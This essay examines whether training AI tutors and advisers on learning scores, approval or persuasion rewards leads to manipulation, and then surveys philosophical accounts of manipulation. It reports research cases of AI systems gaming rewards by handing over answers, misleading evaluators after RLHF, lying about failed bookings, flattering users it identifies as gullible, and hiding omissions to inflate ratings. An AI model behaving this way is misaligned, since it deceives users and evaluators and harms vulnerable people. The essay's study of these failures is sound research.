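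One of the dialogues that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good teaching shows how hard it is to judge whether a tutor has handed over the answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to say what the answer should have been. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, gets the student to work out that 9² is 81. It then hands over a wrong answer by saying that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for the answer. When the student replies "81", the tutor praises it for working this out on its own.

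Giving a pupil the answer is a shortcut, but it isn't clearly manipulation. She may learn less than she should, but she asked for the answer and nobody misled her. The false praise is closer to manipulation, because a human pupil might believe it and overestimate what she can do. However, a single dialogue can't show that training produced the praise. The experiment mainly supports Armstrong's claim that understanding is hard to measure, not his claim about rewarding a correct measure.

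### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to fix the measure by keeping the same frozen student but changing how the tutor earned its reward. The title is an existing term for a problem all tutors face, which is how to give students enough help to keep them from getting stuck without doing the work for them.

The researchers began by testing the student on a problem it hadn't discussed with the tutor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each training problem with new numbers or a new story but kept the method of solution the same. For example, the tutor might help the student find $m^2 - 2m + 1$, where $m$ is a root of $x^2 - 2x - 7 = 0$. The answer is 8, because $m^2 - 2m$ must equal 7. The test then asks for $r^2 - 5r + 10$, where $r$ is a root of $x^2 - 5x - 4 = 0$. Remembering the earlier answer doesn't help the student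 here, but the same method gives 14, because $r^2 - 5r$ must equal 4.

During the test, the student can see only its own side of the conversation, because the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said. A solution that only the tutor wrote down is therefore no use to the student.

The starting score comes from 16 attempts at the new problem before any conversation, so the tutor can't raise the learning gain by lowering that score.

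Finally, Macina and colleagues added two pass-or-fail conditions, which they call gates. A judge model reads the conversation and fails the tutor if it says something false, leaves a student's mistake uncorrected or hands over the solution. Handing over the solution includes naming the key method before the student has tried something, or getting round that rule with a question that performs the key step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?"

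Let $\Delta$ be the student's normalised gain if its share of right answers rises, and the plain change in that share if it doesn't. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that shrinks if the tutor's messages or its private reasoning run too long. If the student goes from 4 right answers out of 16 to 10, the gain is 0.5, and a tutor that was brief enough and passed both gates earns the full 0.5. If it handed over the solution, it gets −0.2 however well the student does.

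To see what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the smallest of their four tutors (4 billion parameters) with one part missing at a time. They tested all the versions on the same 494 problems, with the tutor's words hidden. The last column of the table shows how often a model that scores teaching rated the tutor's next reply above the human teacher's in a separate set of maths dialogues.

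| Training | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates roughly doubled the rate of handover but hardly changed the gain. It was therefore impossible to tell from the student's results whether the tutor had taught the student or given away the answer, even when the test used an unseen problem and hid the tutor's words. The version in the third row often used up its allowance on private reasoning, so 27 per cent of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't give anything away. Its 13 per cent therefore doesn't show that hiding the tutor's words is harmful. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and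 at one size, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The gates only partly stopped tutors from handing over solutions. With the complete method, the 4-billion-parameter tutor still did so in 31 per cent of dialogues. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9 per cent, the same rate as before training. Training clearly reduced the rate only for a 14-billion-parameter tutor, from 98 per cent to 32 per cent.

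These rates also depend heavily on the judge's rules. Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL-7B, a tutor from the 2025 project, and found handover in 83 per cent of its dialogues, compared with 93 per cent for the untrained model. The 2025 judge's rules allowed gradual explanations for struggling students, but the newer rules count many of these as handover. The problems and tests also differed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that the same tutor can look well or badly behaved depending on which reasonable definition of handover is used.

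Both the test and the gates suit mathematics better than they would suit the hospital. A maths pupil needs to learn a method, and she may not learn it if someone else carries it out. A patient needs some facts that she couldn't work out for herself, such as how many people survive each treatment, so telling her those facts is a large part of teaching her. The hospital also couldn't hide the adviser's words from a patient who has already heard them, so it would have to rely on new questions and later tests.

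### Why handover persisted

Reinforcement learning weakens a behavior only if it earns less reward than the alternatives. In Macina and colleagues' method, the tutor holds 16 conversations about each problem, and the algorithm compares each conversation's reward with the average for all 16.

Suppose the tutor hands over the solution in ten of the 16 conversations and teaches in the other six, and both kinds get an average reward of 0.24. Neither kind is better than average, so chance differences cancel out over many problems and the tutor hands over solutions about as often as before. With the gates, the ten handovers get −0.2 each, and the overall average drops to about −0.04. The six teaching conversations are now well above average, so training makes teaching more likely.

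The habit of giving away solutions usually comes from earlier training. Language models learn from text in which answers tend to follow questions, and developers then reward them for being helpful straight away. Two of the untrained models that Macina and colleagues tested gave away the solution in more than 90 per cent of dialogues. We can't tell whether training without the gates made the smallest tutor do so more or less often, because 70 per cent of the untrained version's messages were empty when they reached the student.

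Tutors may also have earned slightly more reward by handing over solutions, despite the precautions. During development, Macina and colleagues caught tutors telling the student the answer and asking it to repeat it. The repeated words became part of the student's own messages, so they stayed visible in the test. Repeating a method this way could help the student with the new problem, though repeating an answer wouldn't. The rules for the gates now forbid the tutor to dictate what the student should say.

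Some tutors also learned to send messages with no real content and were rewarded for improvements the student made by itself. The student improves a good deal without being taught. Tutors that handed over the solution in more than 80 per cent of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14, while every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues therefore don't use the simulated gain to rank tutors. They rely on independent tests of teaching, although models score those too.

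### What else the reward changed

The reward did not specify any teaching technique, so changes in technique show which techniques helped the tutor earn it. Macina and colleagues classified the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves before and after training, in conversations with a different simulated student. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of its moves, and supplying answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, as one would expect with the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 per cent, and requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent. Such requests get the student to write down reasoning that it can use in the test, and many teachers would welcome them for other reasons.

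But the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that the learner can eventually manage without it. This helps the learner over a series of problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so the tutor was never rewarded for it.

Praise and encouragement, by contrast, stayed rare (1.7 per cent of moves before training and 2.0 per cent after), which Macina and colleagues attribute to their having little effect on the reward. If training tends to leave such neutral habits in place, the disappearance of independent work suggests that it lowered the reward, probably because the tutor could have used those turns for questions that improved test results more. An AI adviser rewarded for patients' scores on a quiz straight after each conversation might never learn to prepare a patient with a chronic illness to manage at home.

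### Early diagnoses and insistent students

Handover also happens outside mathematics. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI tutor to lead simulated ward rounds, in which a senior doctor guides a group of trainees through a case. In early experiments, they based the reward largely on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon. They don't report how often this happened, so the evidence is anecdotal.

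He and colleagues dealt with this shortcut by rewarding the tutor's method instead of the students' results. A judge model scores the tutor against a list of criteria, such as asking the group an open question, analysing each trainee's reasoning and being medically accurate. None of the criteria measures whether the trainees get the diagnosis right. If the tutor seriously fails on safety, accuracy or format, its whole score becomes −15. When He and colleagues removed this rule, the tutor's rating for medical professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases.

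Two hundred medical students later tried the tutors and rated ClinTutor-R1 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly higher than the 8.42 for o3, a general model from OpenAI. They were rating the experience, and the Harvard physics students showed that such ratings can be a poor guide to learning. He and colleagues say that longer trials are needed to measure lasting gains.

In the maths experiments the simulated student was instructed to cooperate with the tutor, but real pupils often just want the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on simulated students that used pressure and persuasion to get it. The tutors knew the answers and had instructions not to reveal them. Any restraint TutorRL-7B had learned with a cooperative student mostly disappeared when the student insisted. It revealed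 the answer in 75 per cent of conversations that used a set of prepared requests, the same rate as the untrained model. Against the most effective simulated student, it did so in 83 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the untrained model. When TutorRL-7B did reveal the answer, it took about two turns longer than the untrained model.

Zhao and colleagues found that two precautions helped without further training. The tutor could reason about how to guide the student before replying, or other models could check and rewrite its replies. Either precaution reduced a 32-billion-parameter tutor's rate against the most effective student from 70 per cent to 4 per cent or less. They helped a 7-billion-parameter tutor much less, and its rate stayed at 38 per cent or more.

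### From simulated students to people

A frozen student doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. A lesson affects its score only while the lesson's text is in front of it, so experiments with it can't measure what a person would remember a month later. It also has no lasting trust in its tutor, no confidence that flattery could inflate and no interests that a series of lessons could change. Most of what might count as manipulating a patient has no counterpart in these experiments, so the fact that the tutors mainly learned to hand over answers is weak evidence about what an adviser would learn to do to people.

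More realistic simulated students may help train better tutors. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 individual learners from records of their work in chess, English writing and maths. The chess simulators predicted the player's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when it was asked to play the same role. Yang and colleagues then used a simulator as the reward for training a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor as more accurate, better at guiding and more personalised than one trained against GPT-5.4.

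The simulators are less realistic in how they respond to advice. After a tutor's guidance, the chess simulators switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't show how real players would have reacted, because a language model wrote the guidance and a chess program chose the recommended moves, though Yang and colleagues count it as a strength. A tutor trained with a simulated student that nearly always takes advice might earn most of its reward by naming the best move.

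*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The paper reviews 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. Evidence on whether people retain what they learn, or can apply it to new problems, was even scarcer.

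No published trial seems to have measured how much people learn from an AI tutor that was rewarded in training for students' test scores. The LearnLM trial in British schools comes close, since its pupils did well on new problems, but *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the model only as "pedagogically fine-tuned", which doesn't necessarily mean it was rewarded for pupils' results.

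Researchers have tried reinforcement learning with human students for the narrower task of choosing what the students practise next. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools that combined an AI tutor with such a system. Students whose practice problems adapted to their progress did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pilot with 52 students that compared adaptive practice with a random order, and human tutors with a GPT-4-based tutor. In both cases reinforcement learning controlled only the choice of problems, so it couldn't have taught the tutor to hand over answers.

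## What happens when people's own judgement is the reward?

The hospital could replace its quiz with one question, "Did you understand?", and use the patient's answer as the reward. No measure of understanding is easier to collect, but this one would reward the adviser for getting the patient to believe, or at least say, that she understands. The Harvard physics students' results show how much that belief can differ from what someone has learned.

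By the end of her half hour the patient may feel informed, she may agree with the adviser that surgery is better, and she may be right about how the treatments compare. Because good teaching tends to produce all three, rewarding whichever is easiest to measure can seem good enough. Most of the relevant experiments have rewarded some form of approval or agreement.

Her answer may not even reflect a settled belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research showing that people sometimes answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. They examined two datasets of the kind developers use to train language models. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Those judgements were about values, and a patient probably has more to go on when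 she judges her own understanding. But at the end of a long appointment, she could still easily say "yes, I think so" without having a settled belief.

### Rewarding approval

Developers already use people's judgements to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's replies, developers train a second model to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

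In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. The researchers trained the model with two rewards, one based on imitating people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on imitating the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. In the programming task, student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. To imitate the students' habits, the researchers based the training reward only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

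| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly got better at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change in correctness under the general reward at −1.8 points. The first row is the most worrying for an understanding score. A reader who tossed a coin would have been wrong half the time, and after training the readers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time. (Wen and colleagues counted an unsure reader as disagreeing with the model.)

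The untrained model often exposed its own errors, for example by starting to defend one answer and ending up defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were also harder to read. In one case, an evaluator could see that the untrained model's program had missed a condition. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests for it. The program passed all three, but it passed only 33 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program.

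The models were weak by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time. But the readers had the source text and a financial reason to be accurate, while the hospital's patient doesn't have the clinical trials or the training to read them.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric and weasel words. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions that connect people's preference data with a model's drift towards agreeing with its users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively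 flattering. The withdrawal doesn't by itself show which part of the training was responsible.

### Feedback from users

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to be accurate, but an ordinary user can press thumbs-up for any reason. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones, then started the next round with the updated model.

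In one setting, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a drug they needed after an organ transplant. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. A hospital would create a similar incentive if it asked patients how happy they were with their choice before side effects could appear.

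A model can learn to target the users who reward such behaviour. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from notes on each user's character, and behaved well with everyone else. The researchers then gave it the same message from two versions of a chef who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. It offered to help the "independent" version explore the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" version that his staff and family were weak and to blame.

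An invented example shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose 98 in 100 patients rate candid advice at 0.8 and flattery at 0.2, while the other two rate candid advice at 0.3 and flattery at 0.9. An adviser that is candid with everyone has an average rating of 0.79. If it flatters only those two patients, the average rises to 0.802. The hospital would hardly notice the difference, but the higher average still pushes training towards flattery wherever the adviser can tell the patients apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it. A hospital adviser, however, may have the patient's whole medical record, which could help it identify those who prefer flattery.

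The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model started talking users out of booking. It told one user who was worried about subtitles at a film festival that reading them can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first.

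Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would give ratings, we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real patients would reward flattery. It does show that even a model that starts out behaving well can learn through training to identify such people, if they exist.

### What the evaluator can't see

An evaluator rates what she thinks happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

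Lang and Forré describe an AI's behaviour by a list of features the evaluator cares about. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly she believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much she values it. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

The feedback is too high by $\sum_i (\epsilon_i - \lambda_i) R_i$. An AI can therefore get more approval by performing better or by widening the gap between what the person giving feedback believes and what is true.

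In one of their examples, an evaluator rates computer code. Suppose she values a valid program at 3 and a security hole at −5 (the weights are invented). If she doesn't notice a hole in a valid program, she gives it 3, although its true value to her is −2. If she never notices a hole in anything she rates, her ratings contain no information about the −5 and are equally consistent with her liking security holes.

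Now suppose she notices the hole in another valid program and rates that program −2. If developers know what she noticed each time, they can work out that validity is worth 3 and a hole −5, and correct the first rating. But if they assume she noticed everything, they have two programs with the same features but ratings of 3 and −2. Lang and Forré show that, in general, developers can recover her values if they know her beliefs and the cases she rates are varied enough. Her beliefs needn't all be true, but she must sometimes notice each kind of problem.

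The patient can tell whether an explanation was clear and friendly, but if the adviser leaves out that one treatment often causes lasting pain, she can't mark the explanation down for the omission. If every patient gives a rating before finding out about the pain, collecting more ratings won't show that patients mind not being told. Ratings from people who have since had the treatment would help, because some of them will know what the adviser should have told them.

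In an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons describes two ways an AI can exploit this gap. As a child told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, which made his parents overestimate his work. An earlier paper he worked on with Lang calls this "deceptive inflation". He could also keep walking through the living room with a broom so that they would see him cleaning. This "overjustification" corrected any underestimate of his work but disturbed their television watching. The paper proves that if the policy with the most approval isn't the one people would truly prefer, that policy must involve at least one of the two behaviours. An adviser could inflate its rating by hiding what it had left out, or overjustify by spending ten of its 30 minutes showing the patient how much she had learned. The definitions don't require intention, since a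 system can arrive at either behaviour by trial and error.

Lang and Forré's remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. They suggest using a capable AI model to represent what really happened, and a weaker version of it, or one told to think like a typical evaluator, to represent what the evaluator noticed. They present this as a preliminary idea that still needs experiments. It is also somewhat circular for the hospital, which lacks a good model of what the patient has and hasn't understood. If it had one, it wouldn't need to ask her whether she understood.

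### Rewarding a change of opinion

Developers could also reward an AI for changing what people believe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model that was trying to persuade them.

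The researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This is clearly steering, though it isn't reinforcement learning, because the persuading model itself doesn't change.

With open Llama models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, it increased the shift by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike. Instructions had a larger effect than selection. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one simply told to persuade. But under that instruction, only 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o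 were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. False claims apparently neither increased nor reduced persuasiveness in these conversations, so the reward did not discourage them.

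A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

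The same restriction lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. More claims seem to make people feel better informed even when the claims are false, since inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. People could also barely tell when a partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the suspicion of lying was 0.05. These are correlations, but they suggest that rewarding an AI for making people feel informed would reinforce false claims about as much as true ones.

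Feeling informed may also be hard to separate from being persuaded. In an experiment on charity fundraising, people rated the AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about its methods, and the researchers think this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a reward based on immediate ratings would mostly reinforce changes that don't last.

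None of this measures whether people's opinions improved, because the researchers assigned each model a side and the scores counted a move away from a well-founded view as much as a move towards one.

### Rewarding people for being right

Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward closer to the truth, given for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often than after training on approval. But on the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure. The reward depended on the model's answer, not the reader's, so it did not encourage explanations that helped the reader see why the answer was right.

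Under a reward for readers' own accuracy, the reading model trained on people's verdicts would have scored lower than the untrained model in the main experiment, because readers' accuracy fell from 57 to 42 per cent. The false booking would also have scored badly if anyone had tested whether the user knew that the booking had failed. These results are good evidence for Armstrong's claim that understanding is hard to measure, and against using approval to measure it. They are only analogies for what an adviser would do if the hospital rewarded true beliefs.

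The persuasion experiments are a little more directly relevant to a reward for true beliefs. Such a reward doesn't rule out false statements, and in the comparison with human experts, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

Rewarding accuracy can also turn into rewarding agreement. Suppose the adviser judges 90 per cent of comparisons between treatments correctly, and the patient would judge 75 per cent correctly if she weighed the evidence herself. If she accepts all its answers, her score rises to 90 per cent. The adviser gains 15 points by winning her trust, even if she couldn't give a reason for any of her answers. A transfer test would reduce this gain.

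## Do accounts that judge the means call aiming at understanding manipulation?

Few philosophers who judge influence by its means would call it manipulation just because it aims at a mental state. On most of their accounts, a manipulator must also trick people, pressure them, hide something from them or not care whether they see good reasons. An adviser can steer a patient by explaining the treatments well or by winning her trust in order to raise her score. Armstrong's second claim counts both as manipulation because both aim at a mental state.

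Robert Noggle tests definitions of manipulation against an example in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. Reasons haven't persuaded her, so he might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to withdraw his friendship. People call all these tactics manipulation, but most of the simple definitions leave some of them out.

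### Getting round reason

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so one natural idea is that it bypasses the target's reasoning. The best example is a subliminal advert, which would clearly be manipulative if a message too brief to notice could make people buy Coke, though Noggle adds that such adverts almost certainly work much less well than people imagine. But if manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, Irving isn't a manipulator, because Tonya thinks about what to do whichever tactic he uses.

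A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes too much. Showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body doesn't seem manipulative, even though the pictures may tell them nothing new. Nor does dressing up for an interview, even though it gives little evidence of what someone is like from day to day.

Other philosophers focus on how manipulation damages reasoning rather than how it bypasses it. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the deliberate use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, so that the target fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

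Moti Gorin objects that a manipulator may not need to interfere with reasoning. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) describes his example of a politician who wins votes with rational arguments. She doesn't care whether the arguments are true and uses them only because she expects them to work. The voters may be reasoning well, but she still seems to be manipulating them. Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". If he is right, ruling out manipulation by the hospital's adviser would require knowing why it gave its explanations, as well as whether they were sound.

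### Trickery and pressure

In Noggle's own 1996 account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and a manipulator tries to make them "fall short of these ideals". A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on things that matter less to her choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator in this account because he tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

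On this account, aiming at a mental state is manipulation only if the state is faulty. An adviser that tries to give the patient true beliefs and a sense of what matters is aiming at the ideals that a manipulator tries to make her miss. The account is also less purely means-based than Armstrong's description of the standard view suggests, because it identifies manipulation by the mental state the influencer is trying to produce, even if the attempt fails.

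Philosophers disagree about whether the influencer must regard the mental state as faulty, as in Noggle's 1996 account, or whether it must be faulty in fact, as Hanna requires. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. The difference matters for AI because an AI adviser that learned by trial and error to exaggerate a risk may have no view about whether the patient's fear is excessive. It would then be manipulating the patient under Hanna's definition but not under Noggle's 1996 definition.

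Tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail are the strongest counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't fooling anyone. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

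Iago is a problem for this view, because someone can misdirect a victim without pressuring him. So most of those who count pressure as manipulation say it is only one kind. More recently, Noggle (2025) proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. A tricked person adopts a faulty mental state, while a pressured person acts against her better judgement.

### Hiding the influence

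*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. It defines an influence as covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so.

Framing effects are a good example of this. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90 per cent of people survive it than when told that 10 per cent die, and few would notice that the wording had swayed them. Since a doctor has to use one of these figures, or at least put one first, some writers conclude that choosing the wording deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle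 him to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Likewise, the fact that an adviser has to emphasise something doesn't excuse every choice of emphasis.

The best counterexample to the hidden-influence view is an open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her feel. She cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

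Klenk also objects that the view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car buyer realises that the salesman is playing on his pride, on this view the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Klenk worries that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the guilt trip objection, since we could say the salesman tried and failed to manipulate the buyer, and still blame him for trying.

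Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) think, in *Online Manipulation*, that manipulation is harmful mainly because it undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to make decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that people can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated. The judge who convicts on the prosecutor's evidence may be an example, since she makes up her own mind without error.

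### Not caring about reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator reasons roughly that "I would have chosen *m* even if it did not reveal your reasons", where *m* is the method, although the thought need not be conscious.

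This covers Gorin's politician, who would have used other means if they had won more votes. It also covers Mike, if he keeps talking about his fear because guilt works on Janice and not to show her a reason to stay at home. Klenk first called the manipulator "careless", but the word suggested laziness more than scheming, so he now says "indifferent".

Klenk also wants the account to apply to machines. In his later version, an influence need only have a function, such as keeping people on a website, and nobody has to have intended it. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos that keep people watching, regardless of whether the videos give them any reason to watch.

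Critics can object that the account is far too broad. It covers a great deal of ordinary selling, and Klenk himself applies it to parents who get small children to do things without appealing to the reasons for doing them. He accepts this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is bad by definition. But if parents manipulate their children every day and are often right to, then showing that an adviser manipulates its patients isn't enough to show that the hospital should stop using it.

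### Four axes for AI systems

Many of these accounts refer to what a manipulator believes or intends, which makes them awkward to apply to computer programs. Noggle says one could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that programs can't manipulate anyone, say that programs manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. Carroll and colleagues instead describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can vary. The table applies these axes to two things the hospital's adviser might do if its quiz always covers the same three facts.

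| Axis | Question | Clear lesson | Hidden drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does the behaviour raise the reward in training? | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it had planned the influence? | Yes, if it does so reliably | Yes, if it does so reliably |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | No | Yes |
| Harm | Would she be better off overall without it? | No | Depends on the comparison |

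None of the axes requires a humanlike mind. Incentives are features of the training setup, and covertness and harm concern the person affected. Intent is the difficult axis. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

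Under one definition, by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The adviser could have taught other facts, and drilling earns it more reward. Whether the adviser foresees the effect of drilling is much harder to check, because a language model's picture of the world is hidden in its internal workings.

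A definition of manipulation that left out intent would include accidents. Systems try random variations during training, so an adviser might mislead one patient by chance and never do it again. Incentives don't determine whether a system is manipulating either, since even an untrained system could in principle behave manipulatively by luck.

The clear lesson meets the first two criteria as fully as the drilling does. Armstrong relies on the same two, since the reward favours aiming at a mental state and the adviser learns to aim at it. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulation to avoid having to decide which influences are harmful. They object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A student can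 also meaningfully agree to such influence.

That leaves covertness and harm to separate teaching from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. Coercion doesn't describe Janice's case, since she could still have gone to New York. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to be covert. If the patient had to understand how developers trained her adviser for its influence not to be covert, nearly everything it said would be covert.

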